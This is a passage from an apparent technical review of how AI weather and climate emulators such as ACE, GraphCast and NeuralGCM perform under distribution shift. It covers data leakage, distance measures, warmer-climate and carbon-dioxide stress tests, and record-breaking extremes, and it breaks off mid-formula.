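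Navarro and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding all data after 2014 and by starting from a version of ClimaX pretrained on historical simulations. They acknowledge that part of the problem remains, because ClimaX had already learned from the same family of climate models that produced the test data. The only complete remedy is to check a model's full training history, including data that an earlier team used.

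The effect of leakage on scores varies. Yang and colleagues compared rain gauges whose records were in the Chronos training files with gauges from the same network that were not, over the same years. The records that Chronos could have trained on were, if anything, harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, they found the data consistent with an advantage of at most about 5% of the loss. They then planted copies of some records in the training data of several models. Most models needed between 8 and 80 exposures to a copy before they forecast it noticeably better, and one showed no gain after 320. In its original pretraining, Chronos was probably trained on each day of these records about once.

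That result is reassuring for models that see each example once, but weather models see theirs repeatedly. Forty years of six-hourly states provide only about 58,000 examples, so a model trained for 300,000 iterations, as AIFS-SUBS was, would see each one about five times or more. Yang and colleagues also caution that they studied one variable and do not claim that leakage is generally harmless.

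Researchers can also leak information through their own choices. Roth ran controlled comparisons on 2,047 data sets and measured the inflation in AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Choosing among several versions of a model by their test scores raised the AUC by 0.040 on average. Rescaling the variables with statistics from the whole data set changed it by 0.005 or less. This rescaling is a standard textbook example of leakage, and *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting checklist for scientific uses of machine learning, also warns against it.

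The training and test cases in Roth's data sets mostly come from the same distribution, so this second figure may not apply to shifted tests. If the test set is a warmer climate, its average temperature is among the things that should be hidden from the model. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues therefore compute the scaling from the training season alone.

Shifted tests can also leak information, because developers may know how the shift was made. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) examined a standard shifted benchmark for answering questions about images, in which the mix of answers differs between training and test. Most published methods relied on knowing how its designers had built the split, and often inverted the mix of answers in the training data. Researchers also used the shifted test set to select their models. A model can score well this way without being robust to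 any other shift. Developers who want to tune for robustness need one shifted data set for tuning and a different one for the final test.

### New to people, familiar to the model

A test without leakage can still be easier than it looks. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests on materials databases. In each, they trained a model without one group of materials, such as every compound containing a given chemical element, and then used it to predict the energies of that group. Most models did well on most groups. One neural network had an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that removed an element. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

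Li and colleagues explain this using the model's internal representation of each material, a list of numbers that places similar materials close together. They call a test set *statistically* out-of-distribution if some attribute is distributed differently than in the training data, and *representationally* out-of-distribution if its materials lie outside the region the training data occupy in this internal space. To tell the two apart, they reduced the space to two dimensions and estimated how densely the training data surrounded each test point.

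When magnesium compounds were removed from the training data, 76% of them still fell within the region that the remaining data covered. For oxygen, 87% fell outside it, and on these the R² was close to 0. In another test, the training data contained only materials with up to four elements and the test data only materials with five or more. An earlier study had presented performance on this test as evidence of a new ability to generalise, but 92% of the test materials lay inside the training region, so the test mostly measured interpolation.

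The distinction also affects whether more data helps. Errors on the familiar kind of "unseen" material fell as the training set grew. But when hydrogen was the element missing from the training data, the error rose about fivefold between 10,000 and 1 million training examples, because the model became more closely fitted to materials without hydrogen.

Li and colleagues found that the density estimate predicts errors only on average, and that some points in well-covered regions still have large errors. Judging novelty by a model's own representation is also circular. If carbon dioxide is not among the inputs, air with twice the usual concentration would count as entirely familiar, so researchers need to check the physical inputs as well as the representation.

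### Measuring the distance between two data sets

The density estimate applies to one test case at a time. To measure how far a whole test set has shifted from a training set, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues mainly use the energy distance:

ED = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

Here X and X′ are independent random draws from the training set, Y and Y′ are independent random draws from the test set, and E is the average. The first term is twice the average distance between a training case and a test case. The other two terms subtract the average distance within each set. If the sets have the same distribution, the terms cancel and the energy distance is zero; otherwise it is positive.

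For example, let X be 0 or 2 with equal probability, and Y be 3 or 5 with equal probability. The four equally likely pairs of X and Y give |X − Y| values of 3, 5, 1 and 3, which average 3. Two independent draws of X are equal half the time and differ by 2 half the time, so E|X − X′| is 1, and E|Y − Y′| is 1 for the same reason. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 3 − 1 − 1 = 4.

We can check this with an identity in *Neural Generative Distributional Regression* (2026). For a single variable, the energy distance is twice the area under the squared gap between the two cumulative distributions, which give the probability of a value up to t. The gap is ½ from 0 to 2, 1 from 2 to 3, and ½ from 3 to 5. The area under the squared gap is therefore 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2, and doubling it gives 4 again. Some authors define the energy distance as the square root of this quantity, which here would be 2.

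With several variables, |X − Y| becomes the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. Researchers first rescale the variables, since otherwise a pressure in pascals would outweigh a humidity between 0 and 1.

A related measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), replaces distance with a similarity score called a kernel. A common choice is exp(−d²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as the distance d grows beyond a chosen scale σ. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the first set, plus that within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. For the same four numbers and σ = 2, it is about 0.82. If Y moved further away, the squared MMD would stay below 1.61 while the energy distance would rise by 2 for each extra unit, so the energy distance is more useful for ranking large shifts. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013)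 prove in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* that the energy distance is a squared MMD, up to a constant factor, for one particular kernel, and show that other kernels can detect some differences more readily.

A third measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probability densities. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues estimate it from nearest neighbours. For each case in one set, they compare the distances to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the same set and in the other set. If the second distance is much larger, the other set has few cases nearby. The estimate needs many cases when there are many variables, so they first reduced their four variables to two. The true divergence is infinite if one set includes conditions that never occur in the other, as happens in extrapolation.

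Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tested whether a distance could be due to chance by comparing global monthly averages from 1979 to 1988 with those from later periods. They pooled the months of two periods, split them at random 1,000 times, and counted how often the random halves were at least as far apart as the real periods. The evidence for a shift was stronger for later periods. But random splitting treats months as interchangeable, although neighbouring months resemble each other and an El Niño can last a year, so the method probably overstates the evidence. It also tests only whether a shift exists, not whether it is large enough to harm a model.

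A single distance computed over all the inputs can mislead because it gives weight to variables that barely affect the output of interest. In ClimSim, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues found that spring was further from winter than autumn was, measured over all inputs. Yet models trained on winter predicted the heat radiation reaching the ground better in spring than in autumn. That radiation depends mainly on the temperature and humidity of the air, and spring air is still cold and dry, whereas autumn air keeps some of the summer's warmth. For temperature about 1.5 km up, spring was the closer season.

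The energy distance between years of ClimSim grew over time, although the simulated climate was meant to be constant. The drift came mainly from the stratosphere, which had not settled when the record began, and it disappeared when the researchers set the top 15 of the 60 levels to zero. Computing the distance separately for each output, using only the inputs that matter for it, keeps irrelevant inputs from inflating the distance, but this requires knowing which inputs matter. Any distance between inputs measures only covariate shift. If the relationship between inputs and outputs changes because a variable is missing, the distance can be zero while the errors are large.

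### Comparing errors on different test sets

Besides measuring the shift, researchers want to know how much it harms the model. The obvious measure is the error on the shifted test divided by the error on the ordinary one. Navarro and colleagues report the percentage change between the two errors. Chu and colleagues divide the error in each test condition by the average error in the three training conditions, and this ratio reached 7 or 8 in the hardest conditions.

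These comparisons mix the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the data, because some data are harder for any model to predict. Summer rain in the mid-latitudes falls largely in small, short-lived storms, so even a model trained on summer will make larger errors in summer than a model trained on winter makes in winter. The larger time steps in the tests by Chu and colleagues are also harder to predict, even for a model trained on them.

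Stanley-Clamp and colleagues correct for this with a relative error ratio. If L(i, j) is the error on data set j of a model trained on data set i, the ratio is

e(i, j) = L(i, j) / L(j, j)

The effect of a shift can be measured as the model's error on the shifted test divided by the error of the same type of model trained on the test conditions. Suppose a winter-trained model has an error of 0.9 in winter and 1.8 in summer, and a summer-trained model has an error of 1.2 in summer. This corrected ratio is 1.8 / 1.2 = 1.5. The raw ratio, 1.8 / 0.9 = 2.0, is larger because summer is harder to predict, which accounts for a factor of 1.2 / 0.9 ≈ 1.33.

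The ratio does not measure skill. Suppose a cruder type of model has an error of 2.8 in summer when it trains on winter and 2.5 when it trains on summer. Its ratio is 1.12, so it looks more robust than the first model, but its summer error is more than 50% larger. Similarly, the 38-parameter radiation formula was more robust than a plain neural network but less accurate in every season. Navarro and colleagues' percentage changes should be read with similar caution. Their networks had errors of 0.8 to 1.1 even on ordinary test data, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the best emulators, so they had little skill to lose under a shift.

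The denominator is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because it depends on how useful the data in j are for training. In ClimSim, models trained on autumn predicted summer changes in cloud better than models trained on summer did, which gives a ratio below 1. The autumn data spanned nearly the whole summer range and included more extremes. If j contained few examples, a model trained on it would predict poorly, and the ratio would understate the harm from the shift.

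Computing the ratio requires training a model on the shifted conditions, which is possible for another season or a simulated future but not for observations of 2080. It also means training many more models. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues trained 336 to cover seven designs, four seasons, four regions and three random seeds.

Where retraining is impossible, a physics-based forecast can indicate how difficult the cases are. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares AI forecasts of tropical cyclones with IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. If the errors of both rise and fall together across groups of storms, the variation probably comes from the storms. The AI models mostly followed this pattern, but FCN3 did not. For storms from 2021 to 2023, its track forecasts got worse with each category of intensity, while those of IFS-ENS were worst for category 2 and improved after that. This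 suggests that FCN3 has a weakness with strong storms. The comparison is not conclusive, however, because physics-based models have weaknesses too, and storms that IFS-ENS forecasts badly may not be hard for every model.

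## How do climate emulators behave in climates they were not trained on?

Tests in an unfamiliar climate differ in how much information about that climate they give the model. A ten-day weather forecast starts from a complete description of the warmer air. A longer climate simulation may receive only monthly sea surface temperatures. If the simulated ocean can respond, the model may receive only a carbon dioxide concentration and has to compute the warming itself. Emulators have generally done best on the tests that give them the most information.

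### Ten-day forecasts in a warmer world

*Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues, 2024) tested three weather models trained on ERA5 data from 1979 onwards: ECMWF's AIFS, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather. Each model made a ten-day forecast from every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. The starting states for 2049 came from a physics-based simulation of a world 2.9 K warmer than before industrialisation and about 1.5 K warmer than 2023. Errors in near-surface temperature were about as large in 2049 as in 2023. The forecasts for 1955, which was about 1.4 K colder than 2023, were worse but still skilful. Rackow and colleagues concluded that the dynamics behind a few days of weather may not differ fundamentally in a changing climate.

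The average temperature of the forecasts drifted, however. In 2049, AIFS cooled by 0.04 K a day relative to the simulation and Pangu-Weather by 0.07 K a day. In 1955, AIFS and GraphCast warmed by about 0.3 K over the ten days. All these drifts were towards the climate of the training data. Pangu-Weather also cooled by 0.03 K a day in 1955 and 2023, so a little under half of its drift in 2049 may be unrelated to the warmer climate. GraphCast's global average barely changed in 2049, but only because warming over the tropical oceans offset cooling over land.

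A drift of 0.4 K over ten days hardly affects a forecast score, but it would matter a great deal in a long rollout. If AIFS kept cooling at 0.04 K a day, it would lose the extra 1.5 K of warming in a little over five weeks. The drift would probably slow as the simulated state approached the training climate. Even so, a good ten-day score in a warm climate does not show that a model can stay in that climate.

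The 2049 test may also have been easier than it looks for AIFS and GraphCast, because ECMWF and Google DeepMind had fine-tuned them on data from ECMWF's physics-based forecasting model, and the 2049 simulation uses a version of the same model. Rackow and colleagues suggest that this is why AIFS had smaller errors on the first two days of its 2049 forecasts than in 2023. Mixing data sources does not seem to explain the drift, because when Rackow and colleagues took every starting state from the simulation, the strong cold bias still appeared only in 2049.

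Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, found a similar bias toward past climate in forecasts of recent weather. They compared winter temperatures over land between December 2020 and February 2025 with forecasts from Pangu-Weather and NVIDIA's FourCastNet. Two-day forecasts were too cold by 0.35 K for FourCastNet and 0.26 K for Pangu-Weather. The forecast temperatures most closely resembled ERA5 temperatures from 15 to 20 years earlier. In FourCastNet's nine-day forecasts, the hottest tenth was 0.91 K too cold on average, and the coldest tenth had almost no bias.

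Part of the two-day gap could come from differences between data sets, because the forecasts started from the US weather service's analysis and Landsberg and Barnes scored them against ERA5. Pangu-Weather's bias also shrank to 0.07 K by the ninth day, which a steady drift towards an older climate would not produce.

Landsberg and Barnes's results for ACE2 are harder to explain away. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2*, built this version of ACE to reproduce the past 80 years, with carbon dioxide as an input. They trained it on 1940 to 1995 and most years after 2010, and more than four-fifths of the training years came before 1996. Landsberg and Barnes found that its winters over land from 1996 to 2010 were 0.35 K too cold and again resembled a climate 15 to 20 years older. The bias was largest in the regions and seasons that had warmed fastest. Landsberg and Barnes infer that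 supplying carbon dioxide to a model is not enough to remove the influence of its training climate.

### Eight models, the same oceans

Weather forecasts start from the right climate, but the simulations that Henn and colleagues requested for AIMIP Phase 1 had to maintain it over decades. The models ran continuously from October 1978 to the end of 2024 and received only monthly sea surface temperatures, sea ice and the seasonal cycle of sunlight. The protocol restricted training to ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, leaving 2015 to 2024 as a test period. Six groups submitted eight models with five runs each. One model, DLESyM, had trained on data up to mid-2016, which gave it a small advantage in the test period. Henn and colleagues compared the models with a single run of GFDL-CM4, a conventional climate model from NOAA, that ends in 2014.

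Most of the entries step the atmosphere forward in time with a neural network. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves the equations for large-scale air motion and learns the remaining processes. cBottle generates a separate snapshot of the atmosphere for each moment, given the ocean temperatures, instead of stepping forward in time.

These different designs gave similar results on the historical climate. Most had smaller average errors than CM4, but the comparison favours them because they were trained on ERA5 and CM4 was not tuned directly to it. They also reproduced the effect of El Niño on temperature and rainfall around the world, most of them slightly better than CM4. They understated day-to-day variability for most variables, typically by 2 to 10%.

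The emulators differed more on trends. Most underestimated the warming of recent decades to some degree, even within the training period. NeuralGCM, DLESyM and the two ArchesWeather models came closer than the others to reproducing the rapid warming from 2015 to 2024.

Henn and colleagues then asked for the same simulation with the ocean surface uniformly 2 K warmer, and again with it 4 K warmer. Physics-based models predict that air over the ocean warms about as much as the water, and that land warms more. The table lists how the entries behaved in this experiment alongside their record in the test period. Its last column describes what each network received as "ocean temperature" at points on land.

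| Model | Warming in 2015–2024 | Land when oceans are warmer | Ocean input over land |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | too weak | cools | none |
| cBottle-1.3 | too weak | cools | a constant, not warmed |
| MD-1.5 | too weak | cools | a constant, not warmed |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | closer to ERA5 | warms, but without the extra warming of land | a constant, not warmed |
| DLESyM | closer to ERA5 | warms more than the ocean | interpolated from nearby sea, and warmed |
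| NeuralGCM-HRD | closer to ERA5 | warms more than the ocean | none |

The three models that cooled the land also showed too little warming over the ocean. The spread between models was much larger than in any of the historical comparisons. Rainfall responses also varied widely, though most entries, like CM4, produced more rain in the tropical belts where winds converge.

The three models that cooled the land also followed the recent warming least well. The trend in the ordinary test period was therefore a warning sign, unlike the average errors or the El Niño response. With only six families of model, the match could be luck, since two tests that each picked three families at random would agree completely one time in 20. The trend was also an incomplete guide, because the ArchesWeather models tracked recent warming well and still missed the extra warming of land.

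Henn and colleagues considered whether the filler values over land, listed in the last column of the table, explain the cooling. A network that reads a whole map needs a number at every point, and a warmed ocean next to unwarmed land values never occurred in training. But the ArchesWeather models received the same kind of constant as cBottle and MD-1.5 and did not cool the land, while ACE2.1 cooled it without needing any filler. Henn and colleagues suspect that the networks' sensitivity to changes over very large areas also contributes. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* similarly conjectures, based on its tests, that ACE mixes information across the globe in a way that degrades its response to a uniform change.

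Another possible cause is that Henn and colleagues withheld carbon dioxide as an input so that no network could infer the date from it. The earlier ACE2, which received carbon dioxide, followed the historical warming trend much better than ACE2.1 did, and Henn and colleagues think the missing input is the likely reason. If so, ACE2 was getting much of its warming from the carbon dioxide and too little from the ocean.

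There is no definitive truth for the warmer simulations because nobody has observed an Earth whose oceans are all 4 K warmer. CM4's response is a plausible reference that agrees with theory and with other physics-based models. Comparison with CM4 is enough to judge a cooling of the land implausible, but not to decide whether DLESyM or NeuralGCM is more accurate.

### Separating the ocean from the carbon dioxide

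Researchers can train an emulator on a simulation instead of on ERA5, then run the simulation in the new climate to produce the missing reference data. This tests how well the emulator matches the simulation, not the Earth. ACE's developers have done this with SHiELD for several versions of ACE, and each new kind of test has exposed a fault that earlier tests missed.

The ACE2-SHiELD version was trained on SHiELD runs driven by the ocean temperatures, sea ice and carbon dioxide observed since 1940. It reproduced the historical climate well, including periods held out from training. One experiment kept the observed ocean temperatures but froze carbon dioxide at its 1979 level. In SHiELD, the air near the surface still warmed because the ocean below it did. Clark and colleagues report that ACE2-SHiELD warmed by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020, much less than SHiELD. When the oceans were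 made 4 K warmer, the land in ACE2-SHiELD cooled.

Training on the historical record could not prevent this, because ocean temperature and carbon dioxide rose together and the record constrains only their combined effect. A network that gives too little weight to the ocean and too much to carbon dioxide can fit the record well but will predict too little warming in both experiments. This does not explain why some land cools in the predictions, which requires a further error that varies from place to place.

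Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2-SOM*, went on to emulate much larger changes in carbon dioxide. They coupled ACE2 to a slab ocean, a single well-mixed layer of water whose temperature T follows

ρCh · dT/dt = F + Q

Here ρ and C are the density and specific heat of water, h is the depth of the layer, F is the net flow of heat from the air into the water, and Q is the heat from currents, which the modellers prescribe. The training data came from SHiELD, run with the same kind of ocean, in climates in balance with one, two and four times the 1997 carbon dioxide concentration.

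ACE2-SOM did well at three times that concentration, a level it had not trained on. It reproduced the geographical pattern of warming and rainfall change, and the change in extreme rainfall up to the 99.9999th percentile. It also did fairly well in a 70-year run in which carbon dioxide rose by 2% a year, quadrupling over the run. The trends near the surface were accurate, but the stratosphere had unphysical jumps. In both experiments the ocean stayed roughly in step with the carbon dioxide, as it does in the training data.

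An abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide breaks that link, because the ocean warms slowly. For a layer 50 m deep, ρCh is 2 × 10⁸ joules per square metre per kelvin, so an extra 8 watts per square metre would warm it by only about 0.3 K in 90 days. The air above should stay close to the sea's temperature while the stratosphere cools. In ACE2-SOM, the lower atmosphere instead reached the state of a fully warmed climate within about 90 days, and the stratosphere did so in less than 15. The slab ocean had barely begun to warm, so the extra heat in the air had no physical source. Fourfold carbon dioxide had always come with a warm world in training, so the model had learned to associate that concentration with a warm climate.

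ACE2-SOM also got rainfall wrong under the shift, because of a built-in correction that rescales rainfall to balance the global water budget. When the air suddenly warmed, its water content rose much faster than evaporation could supply, and the correction closed the gap by cutting rainfall by almost 1 mm a day, roughly ten times the drop in SHiELD. ACE2-SOM reached the right climate in the end, so a test that scored only the final years of the run would have missed the failure.

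In 2026, Clark and colleagues changed the training data. They ran SHiELD nine times for five years, each time with the same ocean, which they warmed by a further 1 K every year. Every 30 days they reset the carbon dioxide to

X = 2ⁿ · X₀

where n is a random number between −2 and 2, and X₀ is one, two or four times the 1997 concentration. The same ocean thus occurs with anything from a quarter of the 1997 concentration to 16 times it. The 30 days give the stratosphere time to adjust to each new value.

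The new emulator, ACE2S-SHiELD+, was trained on 90 simulated years, with 30 each from these random runs, historical runs and balanced climates. ACE2-SHiELD was trained on about 132 years and ACE2-SOM on 120. Clark and colleagues also trained a control version on 90 years without any random runs, so the effect of the random-run data can be separated from that of other improvements to the model.

| Test | Earlier version | Control without random runs | ACE2S-SHiELD+ |
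|---|---|---|---|
| Observed oceans, carbon dioxide fixed at 1979 level | surface warms too little | surface close, stratosphere too cold | accurate |
| Oceans 4 K warmer | land cools | better, but still inaccurate | typical error 0.22 K |
| Abrupt quadrupling | full adjustment in about 90 days | slower, but still too fast | matches SHiELD |

In the mildest test, with carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level, the control did nearly as well as the final model near the surface. The two differed clearly only under larger changes. By the end of a ten-year run after an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide, the control had still not reached the right climate.

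Clark and colleagues also trained versions with and without a rule that makes the emulator conserve energy globally. The rule slowed the false jump in the control but did not remove it. Once the random runs were in the training data, the rule made little difference, because the emulator then approximately conserved energy without it. The rule adds the same temperature correction everywhere and cannot fix a wrong prediction of how much heat enters the atmosphere. Each of the four versions was trained only twice, from different random starts, so small differences between them are uncertain, but the effect of adding the random runs was large.

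This success reflects the coverage of the training data more than extrapolation. An ocean 4 K warmer under today's carbon dioxide and a cool sea under fourfold carbon dioxide both resemble combinations that occur in the random runs. Clark and colleagues held the test simulations out of training, but the training data now surround them. Beucler and colleagues conclude from ACE's history that training data must span the combinations of forcings under which people expect to use the emulator. They cite the same pattern in downscaling, which turns coarse climate output into local detail. In the CORDEX-ML-Bench benchmark, networks trained only on historical conditions could underestimate future change, and adding warmer climates to their training improved the results.

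Carbon dioxide is an easy forcing to randomise because it is one number for the whole planet. Particles such as soot and sulphate vary from region to region and over days, and ACE2S-SHiELD+ does not take them as inputs. It also receives a fixed yearly cycle of sea ice whenever it runs with the slab ocean. The emulator became unstable in one of four 1,000-year runs at a constant carbon dioxide level. Water in the stratosphere fell almost to zero in year 506, and the surface then warmed by 1.6 K over about eight years. Clark and colleagues do not yet know why.

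*Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses* changed the network instead of the data. Its version of ACE computes rainfall and evaporation at each place only from the column of air above it, as physics-based models do, and uses a separate radiation code to calculate the heating caused by extra carbon dioxide. The modified emulator reproduced the small fall in global rainfall that follows a sudden rise in carbon dioxide. The experiment kept ocean temperatures fixed, so it did not test whether the approach works over years with an ocean that responds.

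### Choosing which version to keep

Short-range scores also fail to predict results on some tests without distribution shift. During training, developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, and must choose one. The loss measures errors over at most a few days. For ACE2, developers also ran eight five-year simulations after each pass through the training data and measured the error in the resulting climate. Beucler and colleagues show that the checkpoint with the lowest loss does not necessarily have the smallest climate error.

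ACE's developers therefore use long simulations to choose which checkpoint to keep. For ACE2S-SHiELD+, they ran 24 five-year simulations after each training pass, in climates with one, two and four times the 1997 carbon dioxide level, and kept the checkpoint with the smallest error in the average climate. This corrects the mismatch between weather scores and climate. But in all of these simulations the ocean was in balance with the carbon dioxide level, so the procedure could not have favoured a checkpoint that handles an abrupt change well, and it would not have detected the problem with ACE2-SOM.

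### From emissions straight to climate

The networks that Navarro and colleagues tested in 2025 compute temperature and precipitation directly from emissions, without simulating weather. In a test, the networks therefore receive no information about the new climate except the emissions that cause it. Navarro and colleagues trained the baseline networks on the historical period and three emission pathways up to 2100, and tested them on a fourth. They then held out each of the other pathways in turn as the test.

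Surprisingly, ClimaX had more trouble with the lowest emissions pathway than with the highest. Its temperature errors rose by at most 37% when the high pathway was left out of training, and for each of the five climate models it emulated, they rose more when the low pathway was left out. One possible reason is that only the low pathway has steep emission cuts, so no other pathway combines falling emissions with lingering warmth. This could put the low pathway further from the training data than the high one, even though it is cooler.

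The results look much milder in the 2026 study by Navarro and colleagues, which excluded future pathways from training and emulated two climate models. Compared with held-out historical data, temperature errors on the high pathway were about 3 to 5% lower for U-Net and ConvLSTM but 6 to 8% higher for ClimaX. Precipitation errors were 4 to 8% higher for all three networks. ClimaX was still the most accurate network in every test, even though its errors increased the most.

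Networks trained only on historical data had little skill to begin with, so their results don't show that they cope well with a high-emission future. The difference between temperature and precipitation is more informative, because it appears in both climate models and grows with emissions. Testing on temperature alone would make all three networks look more robust than they are.

### Does built-in physics help?

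Early evidence on how hybrid models behave in unfamiliar climates was discouraging, even though they keep equations that hold in any climate and so should have less to extrapolate. In 2024, Clark and colleagues listed several studies in which learned and hybrid models had proved unreliable outside their training range, including a stress test of hybrid models in a warmer climate by Lin and colleagues. A year later, Navarro and colleagues still described extreme warming as a challenge for NeuralGCM.

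The AIMIP results are better. When the oceans were made 4 K warmer, the newer version of NeuralGCM, trained only on ERA5, warmed over land and ocean much as CM4 did. NeuralGCM's equations may be part of the reason, but DLESyM did about as well without them, though it predicts only a handful of variables. The eight models differ in almost every respect, so comparing them cannot show which difference is responsible.

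Beucler and colleagues describe two newer ways to limit how far the learned part has to extrapolate. A hybrid version of the climate model ICON blends a learned rule for convection with a conventional one, and relies less on the learned rule when its estimated confidence is low. CliMA, a hybrid model that some of the review's authors develop, computes carbon dioxide's effect on radiation from physics and learns smaller-scale processes such as the turbulent mixing between clouds and the air around them. Clouds respond both to temperature and directly to greenhouse gases, and the observed record does not separate the two effects. A model that learned clouds from that record alone could fail if temperature and greenhouse gases stopped rising together, for example if people cooled the planet artificially while carbon dioxide stayed high.

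For this reason, Beucler and colleagues set two minimum requirements for AI in climate modelling. The models must allow forcings to be varied independently, and they must undergo stress tests outside their training distribution. These tests should include extremes and histories that did not happen.

The ACE results suggest that the requirement on forcings should be read strictly. ACE2-SHiELD and ACE2-SOM both had a carbon dioxide input, and both gave wrong answers when researchers changed only that input. The input is useful only if it varied independently in the training data or if physical equations represent its effect. AIMIP's first phase includes a stress test but no carbon dioxide input, so it cannot test the direct effect of carbon dioxide.

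Both requirements are hardest to meet for the most desirable models, which learn from the real Earth and could correct the errors of physics-based simulations. The random-carbon-dioxide method needs a simulation that researchers can run under any forcing, but ERA5 contains only one history. Clark and colleagues consider it an open question whether a model can beat physics-based models on the observed period and still respond plausibly to new forcings. ArchesWeatherGen and DLESyM responded more realistically to warmer oceans than ACE2.1 did after the same kind of training, which suggests that network design matters. Clark and colleagues propose training these two models with both inputs on a simulation, where the right answer is available, to find out whether they would also separate the ocean's effect from that of carbon dioxide.

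## Can AI weather models forecast events beyond the historical record?

Even in an unchanged climate, a storm or heatwave can exceed everything in a weather model's training data. Rackow and colleagues found that ten-day forecasts stay skilful in a warmer world, but this is little evidence about such extremes, because a year of weather contains very few of them. To test forecasts of these events directly, researchers have removed the strongest events from a model's training data and retrained it, or scored existing models on days that broke the records of the training period.

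### Deleting the strongest storms

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports the deletion experiment on FourCastNet, one of the models whose forecasts Landsberg and Barnes found too cold. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example of it. One version of FourCastNet trained on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. Other versions trained without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest three on a five-category scale of wind speed. The researchers removed these storms worldwide for some versions, and only from the North Atlantic or the western Pacific for others. For a control version, they removed randomly chosen data instead, to test whether a smaller training set alone makes the forecasts worse. All the versions then forecast category 5 storms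 from 2018 to 2023.

Every version of the model was about equally accurate on global weather, so an ordinary test would not have distinguished them. But the version trained without strong cyclones from any ocean basin could not accurately forecast the category 5 storms. It did not extrapolate from the many weaker cyclones in its training data. The versions trained without strong cyclones from a single basin kept some skill at forecasting category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms in other basins.

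Because the versions differ only in their training data, this is some of the clearest evidence that leaving out a kind of event can cause a failure. But it comes from one early model that issues a single forecast, and from one kind of event. Sun and colleagues also report that FourCastNet does not obey known physical laws, despite its apparent skill. A model that obeyed them might extrapolate better.

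### Rain over Dubai

On 16 April 2024, a storm over the United Arab Emirates brought 259.5 mm of rain to one station in 24 hours, reportedly a national record. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that Dubai Airport received 144 mm, about a year and a half's worth of rain. The storm's rainfall was about twice the highest in the AI models' training data for that region. Even so, GraphCast and AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead, according to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026).

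Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, distinguish two ways a model could forecast events beyond the historical record. In extrapolation, it learns from weaker events and extends the pattern to a stronger one. In translocation, it learns from events of similar strength in other regions and applies the pattern in a new place. They attribute the Dubai forecasts to translocation. This is plausible because a global model uses one set of parameters for the whole planet, and rain that is unheard of in Dubai is common in parts of the tropics. It also matches the cyclone experiment, in which FourCastNet kept some skill when trained without strong storms from one basin, but not when trained without strong storms from any basin.

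Researchers chose the Dubai storm because it happened, so this single case cannot show how often AI models falsely forecast such rain in a desert.

### The 2020 records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a large sample of events instead of single cases. They divided the land outside Antarctica into 244,450 cells, each 0.25 degrees wide, and found the highest ERA5 temperature for each cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. Any higher value in the same month of 2020 counted as a heat record, so an exceptionally mild January day could count as well as a July heatwave. They defined cold and wind records in the same way.

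This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020, counting two times of day. Heat records, the most common kind, make up only about one in 1,100 of the year's cases, so they barely affect an annual average. The records are also far from independent, since one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells.

Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, a single high-resolution run of ECMWF's physics-based model on a grid of about 9 km. Over the whole year, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models had smaller wind errors at nearly all of them. But HRES had the smallest errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The pattern was the same in the 2018 test year.

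The AI models also forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost linearly with how far an event exceeded the old record. The equations in HRES don't limit forecasts to the range of past values. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang says the AI models behave as if they had "an implicit ceiling" near the most extreme values of the past.

Zhang and colleagues knew that choosing cases by their outcome can favour a model that forecasts extremes too often, so they ran a second comparison. This one used the occasions when HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted to ECMWF's operational data both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was again more accurate, though the sample was much smaller. HRES also had better precision-recall curves, where precision is the share of forecast records that occurred and recall is the share of actual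 records that a model forecast.

### What a perfect average would miss

The main reply to Zhang and colleagues is that the models produce different kinds of forecast. A model trained on squared error does best by forecasting the average of all the outcomes possible given what forecasters know at the start, while HRES produces one physically possible course of the weather.

Suppose the temperature on some future day follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, given everything forecasters know today. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is μ. Now keep only the days on which the temperature turns out higher than μ + tσ. On those days, the forecast falls short by an average of

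σ · φ(t) / (1 − Φ(t))

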